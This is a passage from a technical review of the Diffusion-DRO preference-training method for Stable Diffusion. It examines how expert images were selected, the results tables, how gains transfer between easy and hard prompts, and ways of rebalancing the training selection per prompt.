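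This choice has a consequence that the paper does not discuss. With $M = 1$, the two copies have identical weights whenever the program computes an update, so $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_\phi$ are equal. The push-away term is then zero. Its gradient is zero as well, because the gradient of a squared difference is proportional to the difference. $G_{\text{own}}$ doesn't vanish, but it reduces to

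$$G_{\text{own}} = \|\epsilon_\phi(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

which measures how far the model has moved from the original on its own outputs. This number affects only whether the threshold clips the example.

On this reading, Diffusion-DRO is supervised fine-tuning that skips an example once the model's improvement on it exceeds the model's drift by more than 0.001. The model's own images determine which examples are skipped but don't directly change its weights. This is an inference from the printed algorithm and settings, and an implementation that generated images with an older or averaged copy of the weights would behave differently. If the inference is right, the method's advantage over plain SFT comes from skipping these examples, not from the negative examples to which Wu and colleagues attribute it.

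### Why the model's own images do not restore coverage

The algorithm trains only on prompts that have an expert image. It draws a prompt, then an expert image for that prompt, and then generates an image for the same prompt. A prompt without an expert image therefore can't enter the SFT term, the push-away term or the clipping rule. This excludes more than 99% of the dataset's prompts from training, even though the algorithm generates new images. Wu and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their algorithm.

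The program could generate images for other prompts too, since that requires no demonstrations. But the derivation would no longer hold, because $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels only if the expert images and the model's own images have the same distribution of prompts. An image to move away from is also not very informative by itself. If the model draws two pigs when the prompt asked for three, moving away from that picture could lead to four pigs or none.

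The claim that online generation addresses the limits of offline data is therefore true only in a narrow sense. In a fixed set of preference pairs, the rejected images come from other models and may show faults that the model in training doesn't have. Images that the model generates during training reflect its current faults, but only on the prompts that were selected.

How much each of those prompts counts depends on how training samples are drawn. As written, the algorithm draws a prompt first and then one of its images, so every prompt counts equally, however many expert images it has. If the code instead draws from the list of 500 images, as would be common in practice, prompts with more images count for more, as in plain SFT. Weighting prompts equally would reduce the skew among the selected prompts but would not help prompts with no selected images. The clipping threshold could reduce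 the skew further. If most of the 500 images are similar polished portraits, the model may learn them quickly and training may then skip them, leaving more of each update to the unusual images.

Training on a few hundred prompts changes the images for every other prompt too, because all prompts share the same network. The changes could be improvements, such as better lighting, or defects, such as a tendency to leave out the last object in a long prompt. The loss measures neither, and it doesn't penalize moving away from the original model on prompts outside the selection.

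The 500 selected images also influence the images generated for all prompts through the training examples without a prompt. Wu and colleagues replace 20% of the prompts with empty text during training, to preserve the model's ability to generate images without a prompt. They later generate the test images with classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it at each step, and exaggerates the difference between them. Every test image therefore depends partly on the prediction without a prompt, which the selected images helped train.

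### How long the model trains on each image

Training lasts 1,600 updates with a batch size of 256, which makes 409,600 draws in total, or about 820 per image on average. The appendix uses 16 accumulation steps per update in its calculation but gives 32 in another place, which would double both the total and the average. The run takes 20 to 25 hours on four NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics cards.

Training uses each image 820 times, but each use has a new random time step and new noise, which makes memorisation less likely. Stable Diffusion has 1,000 time steps, so a given image appears at a given noise level less than once on average. Still, longer training doesn't add new subjects, compositions or wordings, and there are at most 500 of each.

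### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Wu and colleagues tested the model on the Pick-a-Pic v2 test set and on the HPDv2 benchmark (also called the HPSv2 benchmark), which has 3,200 prompts in four styles. They treated HPDv2 as out-of-domain because the training images came from Pick-a-Pic. They used HPSv2 scores to choose the expert images for the main results, so they left those scores out of the evaluation to avoid rewarding the model for matching the selection rule.

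Four automatic measures remained. ImageReward is a preference scorer like PickScore. The Aesthetic Score rates how attractive a picture is. CLIP Score uses the original CLIP model to measure how well the picture matches the text. The win rate is the percentage of prompts for which the Diffusion-DRO image scores higher.

The baselines include Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version of it trained with SFT on the same 500 images. SPIN-Diffusion, like Diffusion-DRO, uses the model's own generations as negatives, but it takes them from earlier checkpoints and trains in several stages. Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO appear both as released and after a first round of SFT on the 500 images, which gives them the same expert data. Each cell below gives Diffusion-DRO's win rate on Pick-a-Pic v2, then on HPDv2.

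| Diffusion-DRO against | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | CLIP Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.8 / 90.5 | 85.2 / 82.9 | 88.6 / 87.7 | 48.4 / 46.6 |
| SFT on the same images | 71.2 / 70.6 | 58.0 / 57.2 | 57.8 / 62.0 | 66.4 / 65.0 |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 56.2 / 54.9 | 64.8 / 62.8 | 70.6 / 69.8 | 58.2 / 54.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 78.4 / 79.8 | 83.2 / 80.0 | 84.2 / 82.3 | 41.4 / 39.1 |
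| Diffusion-DPO after SFT | 64.0 / 63.6 | 55.0 / 56.1 | 56.2 / 58.8 | 59.0 / 59.9 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 74.2 / 71.2 | 69.0 / 71.0 | 66.6 / 62.8 | 42.2 / 39.8 |
| Diffusion-KTO after SFT | 70.2 / 71.1 | 58.6 / 56.1 | 58.6 / 62.8 | 64.0 / 65.3 |

Diffusion-DRO wins every comparison on the first three measures. Its lead over SFT is probably real, because Wu and colleagues chose the SFT checkpoint by its PickScore on the test set, which favours SFT.

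Most of the improvement over the original model comes from the selected images. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, SFT alone achieved two thirds of Diffusion-DRO's gain in mean PickScore and 87% of its gain in ImageReward. If the selected images are biased towards easy prompts, a better loss function can correct for that only to a limited extent.

Wu and colleagues also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each pair of models, they sampled 60 HPDv2 prompts, 15 from each style, and collected 35 responses per prompt. They suggested completeness of detail, artistic quality and match with the prompt as criteria, and let participants decide how much each mattered. Diffusion-DRO won 75% of the comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 66.67% of those with Diffusion-KTO after SFT and 56.67% of those with Diffusion-DPO after SFT.

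The appendix defines these figures as the shares of prompts on which a majority of participants preferred Diffusion-DRO. The conference slides by Wu and colleagues describe them as shares of cases in which participants preferred it, which might suggest shares of the 2,100 individual responses. The figures fit the appendix's definition, as they correspond to exactly 45, 40 and 34 of the 60 prompts. The effective sample is therefore 60, and the 95% intervals are wide. They run from about 63% to 84% against the original model, 54% to 77% against Diffusion-KTO and 44% to 68% against Diffusion-DPO. People clearly preferred Diffusion-DRO to the original model, but the study doesn't establish that they preferred it to Diffusion-DPO after SFT.

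### Evidence against a severe narrowing

The model improved slightly more on HPDv2 than on Pick-a-Pic, though it should have done much worse on HPDv2 if it had improved only on prompts close to its training prompts. The mean PickScore rose by 0.84 on the Pick-a-Pic test set and by 0.90 on HPDv2, and the mean HPSv2 score rose by 1.61 and 1.69. Training on at most 500 prompts improved the scores on about nine tenths of the 3,200 HPDv2 prompts, which came from another source.

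The published win rates combine the four HPDv2 styles, but they still limit how badly Diffusion-DRO could have done on any one style. A PickScore win rate of 90.47% leaves about 305 losses. Even if all of them were on the 800 prompts of one style, Diffusion-DRO would still have won 62% of that style's comparisons. The same worst case for ImageReward gives 51%. So no style got worse overall on these two measures, whatever mix of styles the 500 images had.

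The spread of the scores also looks more like the result of a general improvement than of one confined to prompts that already scored well. If easy prompts had improved and hard ones had not, the gap between their scores should have grown. For example, if the half of the Pick-a-Pic prompts with the higher typical PickScores had gained twice the average gain and the other half nothing, the standard deviation of the scores would have risen from 1.36 to about 2. It rose to 1.42. The standard deviation of HPSv2 scores fell slightly, from 1.81 to 1.75, and that of ImageReward scores fell from 1.07 to 0.85.

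A milder effect is still possible. The 305 losing prompts could include most of the benchmark's hard prompts. Since preference scorers can fail to penalize errors such as the wrong number of objects, PickScore could also rise on hard prompts even if fine-tuning only made the pictures more attractive.

### CLIP Score is the weak point

Diffusion-DRO does not improve on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in CLIP Score, the metric that comes closest to measuring whether the model still follows its prompts. With experts selected by HPSv2, its win rate over Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 48.40% on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts and 46.59% on 3,200 HPDv2 prompts. The Pick-a-Pic result is within chance of a tie. The HPDv2 result is probably a small but real loss, since chance would rarely move the rate more than 2 points from 50% with that many prompts.

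With experts selected by PickScore, the rates were 58.60% on Pick-a-Pic, a clear gain, and 51.06% on HPDv2, roughly a tie. The table compares mean CLIP Scores with those of methods trained on much more data. It gives each score as a change from the original model, which scored 0.3369 on Pick-a-Pic and 0.3532 on HPDv2.

| Model | Training data | Change on Pick-a-Pic v2 | Change on HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
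| SFT | 500 images, chosen by HPSv2 | −0.0076 | −0.0117 |
| Diffusion-DRO | 500 images, chosen by HPSv2 | +0.0021 | −0.0011 |
| Diffusion-DRO | 500 images, chosen by PickScore | +0.0077 | +0.0028 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs | +0.0058 | +0.0052 |
| Diffusion-KTO | Pick-a-Pic v2, liked and disliked images | +0.0069 | +0.0047 |
| Diffusion-SPO | Pick-a-Pic v1 | −0.0219 | −0.0315 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the decline under SFT to the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CLIP share text encoder weights trained on a very large dataset. Fine-tuning on a few images moves the model slightly away from what it learned with that encoder, which lowers its agreement with CLIP.

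The text encoder can't have changed in the released Diffusion-DRO model, because the usage instructions by Wu and colleagues load only a new denoising network and take everything else, including the encoder, from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. So the deviation must lie in how the denoising network responds to the encoded text. This explanation is close to one based on coverage, in which the network learned to turn text into pictures from a huge range of captions and then trained on at most 500.

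If the decline is a general disturbance that CLIP Score picks up because of the shared encoder, it should affect all prompts about equally and may not matter much to users. If it comes from poor coverage, it should be concentrated on prompts unlike the selected ones.

Some of the results support the coverage explanation. Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO also change the denoising network, yet their CLIP Scores rise, and both train on the full range of Pick-a-Pic prompts. On HPDv2, Diffusion-DPO keeps 90% of its gains and Diffusion-KTO keeps 68%, while Diffusion-DRO with PickScore's selection keeps 36%. One would expect this if a model follows prompts better mainly when they resemble its training prompts. But the differences are a few thousandths of a point, and the methods differ in many ways besides their data.

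Coverage can't fully explain the drop in CLIP Scores. SFT and Diffusion-DRO used the same 500 images, yet SFT's scores fell far more. Training too hard on a small set also seems to do damage, which the clipping threshold may limit. Diffusion-SPO, which trains on preferences between partly denoised images, had by far the lowest CLIP Scores although its data were not restricted to a top 500. Selecting images with PickScore instead of HPSv2 removed the drop without increasing the number of images. PickScore may have selected more varied prompts, or images that matched their prompts better.

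### The effect of using more images

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of expert images, K, using HPSv2 as the scorer, and trained both SFT and Diffusion-DRO on each set. Diffusion-DRO continued to score higher than SFT on PickScore, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. CLIP Score rose consistently with K, which they again attribute to the encoder that CLIP and Stable Diffusion share.

Better coverage of hard prompts could produce the same rise, even if the skew toward easy prompts hardly changed. In the invented example with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the top 500 images included about 10 from hard prompts. Under the same assumptions, the top 5,000 would include about 210. The share from easy prompts would fall only from 98% to 96%, but the model would train on about twenty times as many images from hard prompts.

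Increasing K also lowers the average score of the expert images and, if the number of updates stays the same, means the model trains on each image less often, which reduces overfitting. The ablation can't separate these effects. A more informative experiment would keep K at 500 and vary only the number and difficulty of the prompts behind the images. If text match improved as the prompts became more varied, coverage would be the likely cause.

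### No test separates simple from complex prompts

None of the published results for Diffusion-DRO are broken down by prompt complexity, and the sample images can't substitute for that breakdown. Wu and colleagues show images for 16 prompts, including "A monkey wearing a jacket" and "A bike parked in front of a doorway". Diffusion-DRO correctly depicts some subjects that other models get wrong, such as a lemon wearing sunglasses and a dragon sitting on a couch. These examples suggest that it can follow simple relations between two objects, but none of the 16 prompts specifies an exact number of objects greater than one, and Wu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the prompts.

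T2I-CompBench is a suitable benchmark because it measures different aspects of composition separately. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025), which introduces another preference method, describes how the benchmark does this. A visual question-answering model checks colour, shape and texture, an object detector checks spatial relations, and CLIP checks non-spatial relations. Complex prompts are a further category, normally scored by combining all three checks. A single CLIP Score for the whole prompt can't show which of these aspects got better or worse.

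Later work on preference training has started to include such tests, but apparently not for Diffusion-DRO. In *ToPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with a version of Diffusion-DPO that gives more weight to image regions where the two candidates differ in ways the prompt mentions. They report better results than Diffusion-DPO on both preference and compositional benchmarks after only 500 updates. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which trains on ranked lists of images for the same prompt, lists Diffusion-DPO, DSPO, Diffusion-KTO, MaPO and InPO as its baselines. It measures human preference alignment with the same five automatic scores as the Diffusion-DRO paper, so that evaluation has the same limitation.

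The Diffusion-DRO weights are public, so anyone could compare them with the original model on T2I-CompBench or GenEval 2 without new training. If the model has narrowed, its scores would rise on single objects and colours but stagnate or fall on counting, spatial relations and complex prompts. An SFT model trained on 500 images from randomly chosen prompts would be a useful control, because any fine-tuning on so few images might hurt performance on complex prompts first, even without a bias towards easy ones.

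## Does training on easy prompts produce a model that is good only at easy prompts?

Diffusion-DRO's preference scores rose about as much on the HPDv2 prompts as on Pick-a-Pic, while its CLIP Scores barely changed. So training on a few hundred prompts seems to improve some qualities of a model's images on both sets of prompts and leave others almost unchanged. To find out which qualities improve, researchers have to train on prompts of one difficulty and test on prompts of another. They have done roughly this in a few experiments with image and language models, with conflicting results.

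### From 45 animal prompts to 500 complex ones

The closest test for image models is in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces TailorPO, a version of DPO for diffusion models. At each denoising step, TailorPO produces two slightly cleaner versions of the same half-finished image, estimates the score each would reach when finished, and trains the model to favour the one with the higher estimate. A variant, TailorPO-G, also alters the favoured image to raise its score before training on it.

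Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 prompts about common animals, then tested it on 500 complex prompts from Pick-a-Pic, such as "A cat that is riding a horse without a leg". The animal prompts were much easier for the original model, which had a mean ImageReward of 0.65 on them and −0.04 on the complex ones. They ran the experiment with five scores as the training goal, four of which were preference or aesthetic scores. The fifth was JPEG compressibility, which rises as the image file gets smaller. The table shows how much of each gain on the animal prompts carried over to the complex ones.

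| Score | TailorPO's gain on animal prompts | TailorPO's gain on complex prompts | Share carried over, TailorPO | Share carried over, TailorPO-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 99% | 88% |
| Compressibility | 98.80 | 91.63 | 93% | not tested |
| PickScore | 0.14 | 0.11 | 79% | 40% |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.87 | 0.57 | 66% | 65% |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.15 | 27% | 48% |

Every score rose on the complex prompts, so the model did not become good only at animals. Ren and colleagues conclude that their method improves images across prompts instead of overfitting to simple ones. The scores support this, but the share of the gain that carried over to complex prompts varies a lot by score. They also tested three older methods, and for all five methods at least 88% of the HPSv2 gain carried over, but only 27% to 63% of the ImageReward gain did.

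When models were trained for compressibility, their images for complex prompts became almost as compressible as their images of animals. The examples in the paper show that these models draw blank backgrounds. The training changed images in the same way whatever the prompt, and the change had nothing to do with following the text. Training can therefore transfer well to complex prompts without making the images match those prompts better, and it can even make them match worse.

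In an appendix, Ren and colleagues trained on 4,000 complex Pick-a-Pic prompts and again tested on 500 prompts from that dataset. They do not compare the results with those from training on animal prompts, but ImageReward was higher after training on the complex prompts, at 0.38 with both versions of the method compared with 0.11 and 0.25. The Aesthetic Score, which depends only on the picture, was lower, at 6.05 and 6.24 compared with 6.26 and 6.45. Animal prompts were thus at least as useful for making pictures attractive, while complex prompts did more to raise ImageReward, which also depends on the text. But the two sets of 500 test prompts may differ, and the 4,000 training prompts are more varied than the 45 animal prompts as well as more complex.

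TailorPO also compares the model's own images for the same prompt, whereas Diffusion-DRO imitates a fixed set of selected images. The evidence for transfer comes from automatic scores and a few sample images, since the ten participants in the user study judged only animal pictures.

Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Projection*, fine-tuned SDXL on images for a single prompt and measured how well its new images matched the text. For one prompt, the score rose by 4.66 on "seen" data but by only 0.18 on "unseen" data. Both figures are for the same prompt, and "unseen" refers to new starting noise, so the smaller gain isn't evidence that the model would do poorly on other prompts.

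### Small training sets that taught a style

Two results from 2023 suggested that a small training set can improve a model on a wide range of prompts. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained an image model on 1.1 billion images and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 that people with a knowledge of photography had picked for qualities such as composition and lighting. Annotators found the fine-tuned model's pictures more appealing than the original model's in 82.9% of cases on 1,600 standard test prompts, and in 91.2% on 2,100 prompts based on what real users ask for.

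The fine-tuned model won 36.7% and 47.9% of the comparisons on faithfulness to the text. Annotators could declare a tie, and Dai and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model still beat the earlier one by a significant margin. They suggest that the model could already produce beautiful images before fine-tuning, but not reliably, and that training on the 2,000 examples restricted it to its better outputs. This would explain why the effect spread to subjects outside the training set. It also implies that this kind of fine-tuning can't restrict a model to correct pictures of five objects if the model almost never produces any.

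Emu's small training set avoided the skew that global selection can cause. Before anyone picked images by hand, Dai and colleagues used a classifier to draw them from specific domains, such as portraits, food, animals and landscapes, so that no category dominated. They also stopped training after at most 15,000 updates, or about 480 uses of each image, although the loss was still falling. They warn that longer training on so few images makes the model worse at general visual concepts.

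In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 prompts and answers. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. From this, the researchers argued for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format and style to use with users.

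The 1,000 answers had a uniform style, but Zhou and colleagues chose varied prompts. From Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, they sampled across subjects and took the highest-scoring questions in each. Training on 2,000 varied prompts from Stack Exchange produced a significantly better model than training on 2,000 uniform ones from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, though they acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways.

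*LIMA* also includes a small test of transfer. The model failed on 4 of 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data, and on 6 of 50 ordinary test prompts. The sample is too small to show that the rates are similar, since the true failure rate on unfamiliar prompts could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. These prompts were also unfamiliar in format, such as a request to write stand-up comedy, and not necessarily harder.

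Later work found a clearer limit. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from the LIMA data with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of the task being tested, either school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. Training on the task itself worked much better in both cases. *LIMA* contains weaker evidence of the same limit. Its model could hold a conversation after training only on single exchanges, but adding 30 example conversations greatly improved this ability.

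### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

None of these experiments varies difficulty systematically. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, did this for language models. They took six sets of test questions on science, mathematics and reasoning, and collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each. From these they estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for each model and a difficulty $\beta_i$ for each question, using the Rasch model from educational testing:

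$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a question in place of the opponent.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset by difficulty into ten equal groups. They fine-tuned a model on one group, tested it on the other nine, and compared its accuracy with that of the original model. They repeated this for every group and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

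Gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the gap grew. When the gap was large, accuracy often fell below the original model's. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of expert knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group improved on the neighbouring groups but did poorly from the middle of the range upwards. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either, and on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, it made the model worse at them.

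The pattern did not hold equally across datasets and models. On ARC, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning changed almost nothing at any level. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Qwen models showed moderate transfer between levels, but Llama models mostly showed none. Some of the groups were also very small, with about 130 questions for GSM8K and 76 for MuSR, a set of long stories with questions. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because groups of fewer than 55 questions were too small for the models to learn from, and MuSR's groups are only slightly larger.

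A fine-tuned model could also score below the original because the training answers were in an unsuitable form, as happened with the MATH dataset. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions made every model worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions written by the models. But the form of the answers alone would not explain why accuracy depends on the gap between training and test difficulty, whether the training problems are easier or harder than the test ones.

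Earlier studies disagree. As Kordi and colleagues summarise them, Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy data solved hard problems almost as well as models trained on hard data, whereas Pikus and colleagues (2025) got the best results from training on the hardest examples. Ding and colleagues (2024) found that training helped most on questions of similar difficulty. Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to difficulty ratings based on human judgment and partly to comparisons of only two or three broad levels. The training methods also differed. Pikus and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which may transfer differently from imitation.

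Human ratings seem to be a poor guide to how difficult a question is for models. In the new data the two had little correlation, and a question for eight-year-olds about pushing a rolling ball was in the hardest group. This is a further reason not to measure the difficulty of image prompts by their length or apparent simplicity.

The results are the best evidence here that training only on easy examples can produce a narrow model. They do not show that a balanced set would solve the problem, because every model trained on a single difficulty level and none was compared with a model trained on an equally large mixture of levels. Kordi and colleagues recommend a range of difficulties in training data, which is a sensible inference from their results, but they did not test it.

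### Hard examples can also do harm

Adding hard examples to an easy training set may make a model worse. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most difficult preference pairs lowered the win rate of language models trained with DPO by 9.4% overall. Training on the easier half of one dataset instead of all of it raised a Mistral model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%, and a Llama model's from 15.5% to 25.3%.

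To measure difficulty, Gao and colleagues split the data in half at random, trained a model on each half, and computed its DPO loss on each pair in the other half. They did this for three random splits and averaged each pair's losses. A pair is difficult if models that were not trained on it fail to rank the response that the annotators preferred above the other one.

Their preferred explanation for the harm is that the hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. Consistent with this, the best share of the data to keep, starting from the easiest, rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Incorrect labels could also make a pair look difficult, but swapping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. Changing the learning rate did not help either, and presenting the easy pairs first had little effect compared with leaving out the hard ones.

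A difficult pair is not the same as a difficult prompt, so this finding is not necessarily an argument for easy prompts. Two almost equally good poems about spring form a difficult pair, although any model can write such a poem. A correct answer and a page of nonsense form an easy pair, even if they respond to a hard mathematics problem. The finding also applies to DPO, where the model has to tell two responses apart. A correct picture of five objects in the right places could still be a useful example to imitate, even for a model that rarely draws one.

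Diffusion-DRO also keeps a much smaller share of its data, about 0.05% of its pool, whereas Gao and colleagues kept at least half of their pairs. They found that keeping only the very easiest pairs also gave worse results. Their win rate is an average over 805 test prompts, so the gain from dropping hard pairs could have come mostly from easy prompts.

### Style may carry over where content does not

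Distinguishing style from content could reconcile most of these findings. A model can learn lighting, finish or a polite tone from almost any prompt, because these features appear in every example and can be applied to every output. But it may learn counting, spatial relations and multi-step reasoning only from examples that contain them. For example, a picture of one dog can't show a model how to place a dog to the left of two cats.

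For image models, the distinction would explain why training on animal prompts improved attractiveness more than training on complex prompts did, but improved ImageReward scores less. It also fits the results for Emu, which gained more in appeal than in faithfulness, and for Diffusion-DRO, which had higher preference scores but no better CLIP Scores. For language models, it would explain why the LIMA data gave a model a good conversational style but taught it much less mathematics than 1,000 mathematics examples did.

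The HPSv2 results in the TailorPO experiment fit less well. HPSv2 scores depend on the text as well as the picture, yet nearly all of the gain carried over to complex prompts. In practice, the scores may depend mainly on style, but this is a guess without a separate check of whether the images matched their prompts.

The results of Kordi and colleagues also only partly support this explanation. Questions in the same dataset mostly call for similar skills, at least in school mathematics, yet transfer between difficulty levels was often weak even there. Perhaps harder questions need steps that never occur in easy ones, or perhaps difficulty matters in its own right. Their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it sorts questions by how often models fail, not by what the questions require.

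The distinction is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. A direct test would train one image model on single objects and another on correct pictures of several objects in specified positions, with the same number of prompts and equally attractive images in both sets. If the hypothesis is right, both models should produce more attractive pictures for all kinds of prompts, but only the second should get better at placing objects. If the first model got just as much better at placing objects, a skewed selection would matter far less than Wu and colleagues fear.

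### Why average scores can hide the problem

The usual evaluations are badly suited to finding such a difference, because an average gain depends on the mix of test prompts. If a share $w$ of them is easy, then

$$\text{average gain} = w\cdot\text{gain on easy prompts} + (1-w)\cdot\text{gain on hard prompts}$$

If 80% of the prompts are easy, a model that improves by 1 on those and not at all on the hard ones has an average gain of 0.8, which looks like a broad success. A win rate can mislead in the same way. A model that wins 95% of comparisons on easy prompts and 50% on hard ones wins 86% overall.

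Preference scores can also rise on hard prompts without the model getting any better at what makes them hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image's score is its attractiveness plus one point if the image matches everything in the prompt. Fine-tuning raises attractiveness by 0.5 on all prompts, and it makes full matches slightly more common on easy prompts but slightly less common on hard ones. Average scores on hard prompts still rise, because the gain in attractiveness is larger than the loss from fewer full matches.

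| Prompts | Share of the test | Change in mean score | Correct images before | Correct images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | +0.54 | 90% | 94% |
| Hard | 20% | +0.48 | 10% | 8% |
| All | 100% | +0.53 | 74% | 77% |

The model has got worse at hard prompts, but only the share of correct images for those prompts shows it. Both overall averages improve, and the preference score rises almost equally for easy and hard prompts. A useful test therefore has to separate easy from hard prompts and measure correctness separately from appeal.

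### What a test split by difficulty would report

Such a test would sort prompts into perhaps five or ten groups by how often the original model satisfies them, then report each group's preference scores and share of correct images before and after fine-tuning. It should include the easy groups because, as Kordi and colleagues point out, better results on hard questions do not guarantee that a model is still good at easy ones. A benchmark of only very hard problems can therefore miss a decline on easier ones.

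Researchers would need one set of images to sort the prompts by difficulty and a fresh set to measure the original model's success. Otherwise the hardest group will seem to improve even if fine-tuning has no effect. Suppose the original model satisfies a prompt 20% of the time. With four images, there is a 41% chance that all of them fail, which would put the prompt among those the model can never satisfy. If fine-tuning changed nothing, new images would still succeed 20% of the time, and this would look like progress.

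Ratings can instead be based on many models, like those of Kordi and colleagues. This allows different models to be compared on the same groups. The ratings are also very stable, since a random quarter of the models puts the questions in almost exactly the same order. But whether a training set lacks examples that a particular model needs depends on which questions are hard for that model, so that model's own failure rate is more relevant for judging a selection method.

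The hard groups also need many images, because successes there are rare. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% correct with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes roughly 680 images from each model in that group. GenEval 2 has 100 prompts at each level of complexity, so about seven images per prompt might be enough, or somewhat more if images for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Generating these with Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes little computing compared with the 20 hours or more needed to train Diffusion-DRO. If people had to check the images, that would take more work than generating them.

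## Selecting and scoring examples within each prompt

Several methods can correct a skewed selection without new images, either by choosing differently from the existing pool or by giving the chosen images different weights. Each method has a drawback.

### Keeping the best image for each prompt

The simplest correction ranks an image only against others for the same prompt and keeps the winner:

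$$x^*(c) = \arg\max_{x\,\in\,\text{pool for } c} s(c,x)$$

When examples are selected within each prompt, an offset shared by all of a prompt's scores can't change which example is chosen, and every prompt gets an example, however difficult the prompt is. Diffusion-DRO's loss would not have to change, because Wu and colleagues already define a separate set of expert images for each prompt.

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) selects training data this way. In each round, the model generates K outputs for every prompt in a batch, a reward model scores them, and the model trains on the highest-scoring output for each prompt. An appendix describes a global variant, which generates one output for each of many prompts and keeps the top 1/K overall. Dong and colleagues mainly rank within prompts because their reward model learned from same-prompt comparisons, so they consider comparisons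 between prompts "meaningless". They say global ranking is more sample-efficient but don't explain why. One likely reason is that it can exploit differences between prompts as well as between outputs, in which case part of the efficiency comes from favoring easy prompts.

The RAFT paper also tested its method with faulty rewards on a language model. For a random fifth of the prompts, the experiment shifted all rewards by a common amount between −0.75 and 1 and added random noise. RAFT still performed well, whereas PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward. The common shift can't affect a ranking within a prompt, so the experiment mainly shows that RAFT tolerates the noise.

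This balance lowers the scores of the selected images. Pick-a-Pic v2 has about 17 images per prompt, and the best of 17 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. In the invented example with easy and hard prompts, the expected best score is therefore +2.3 for an easy prompt and +1.3 for a hard one. The images selected globally, with a cut-off of +3.6, average about +3.9.

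Most of this loss comes from having so few images per prompt. Global selection keeps about one image in 2,060, while picking the best image for each prompt keeps one in 17. With 2,060 images per prompt, the best images would average +3.9 for easy prompts and +2.9 for hard ones, or +3.4 overall. Balancing the prompts would then lower the average score by only about half a point.

The winning image can also be a bad one. If a model satisfies a prompt 1% of the time, a set of 17 images has only a 16% chance of including a correct one, and otherwise the selected example is wrong. The chance is even lower for prompts with fewer images, and a prompt's only image wins by default.

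A minimum score would remove the worst of the selected images but bring back some of the skew toward easy prompts. The table shows a minimum score applied to the best of 17 images in the invented example.

| Minimum score | Easy prompts that keep an example | Hard prompts that keep an example | Easy prompts' share of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.0 | over 99% | 69% | 59% |
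| 2.0 | 69% | 10% | 87% |
| 3.0 | 10% | 0.4% | 96% |

Using a low minimum score as a compromise would again compare scores from different prompts, so an offset between them could exclude a prompt whose images are good.

### Limiting the number of examples per prompt

When a test passes many outputs for some prompts and few for others, a cap $m$ limits how many each prompt contributes:

$$\text{examples kept} = \min(\text{outputs that pass},\, m)$$

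*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes ReST-EM, which trains language models on their own solutions to mathematics and programming problems and caps the number used per problem. The model generates many solutions per problem, and an automatic check finds the correct ones. The original model then trains on these, up to the cap, and the improved model generates the next set. Singh and colleagues say that STaR, an earlier method, generates only one solution per problem, which amounts to a cap of one.

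In the earlier pass/fail example, with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.05, the easier prompt contributes 18 times as many examples as the harder one. A cap of two examples per prompt reduces the ratio to about 4 to 1, and a cap of one reduces it to 2.5 to 1. No cap can reduce it further, because the harder prompt has no correct output to keep 60% of the time.

Capping the number of images per prompt might, on its own, change Diffusion-DRO's top 500 very little. If one prompt supplies ten of the images, a cap of one frees nine places, but the next-highest-scoring images fill them, and these mostly come from other easy prompts. In the invented example, easy prompts would still supply about 98% of the images.

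### Subtracting each prompt's average score

Instead of changing how many images a prompt contributes, one can change the score:

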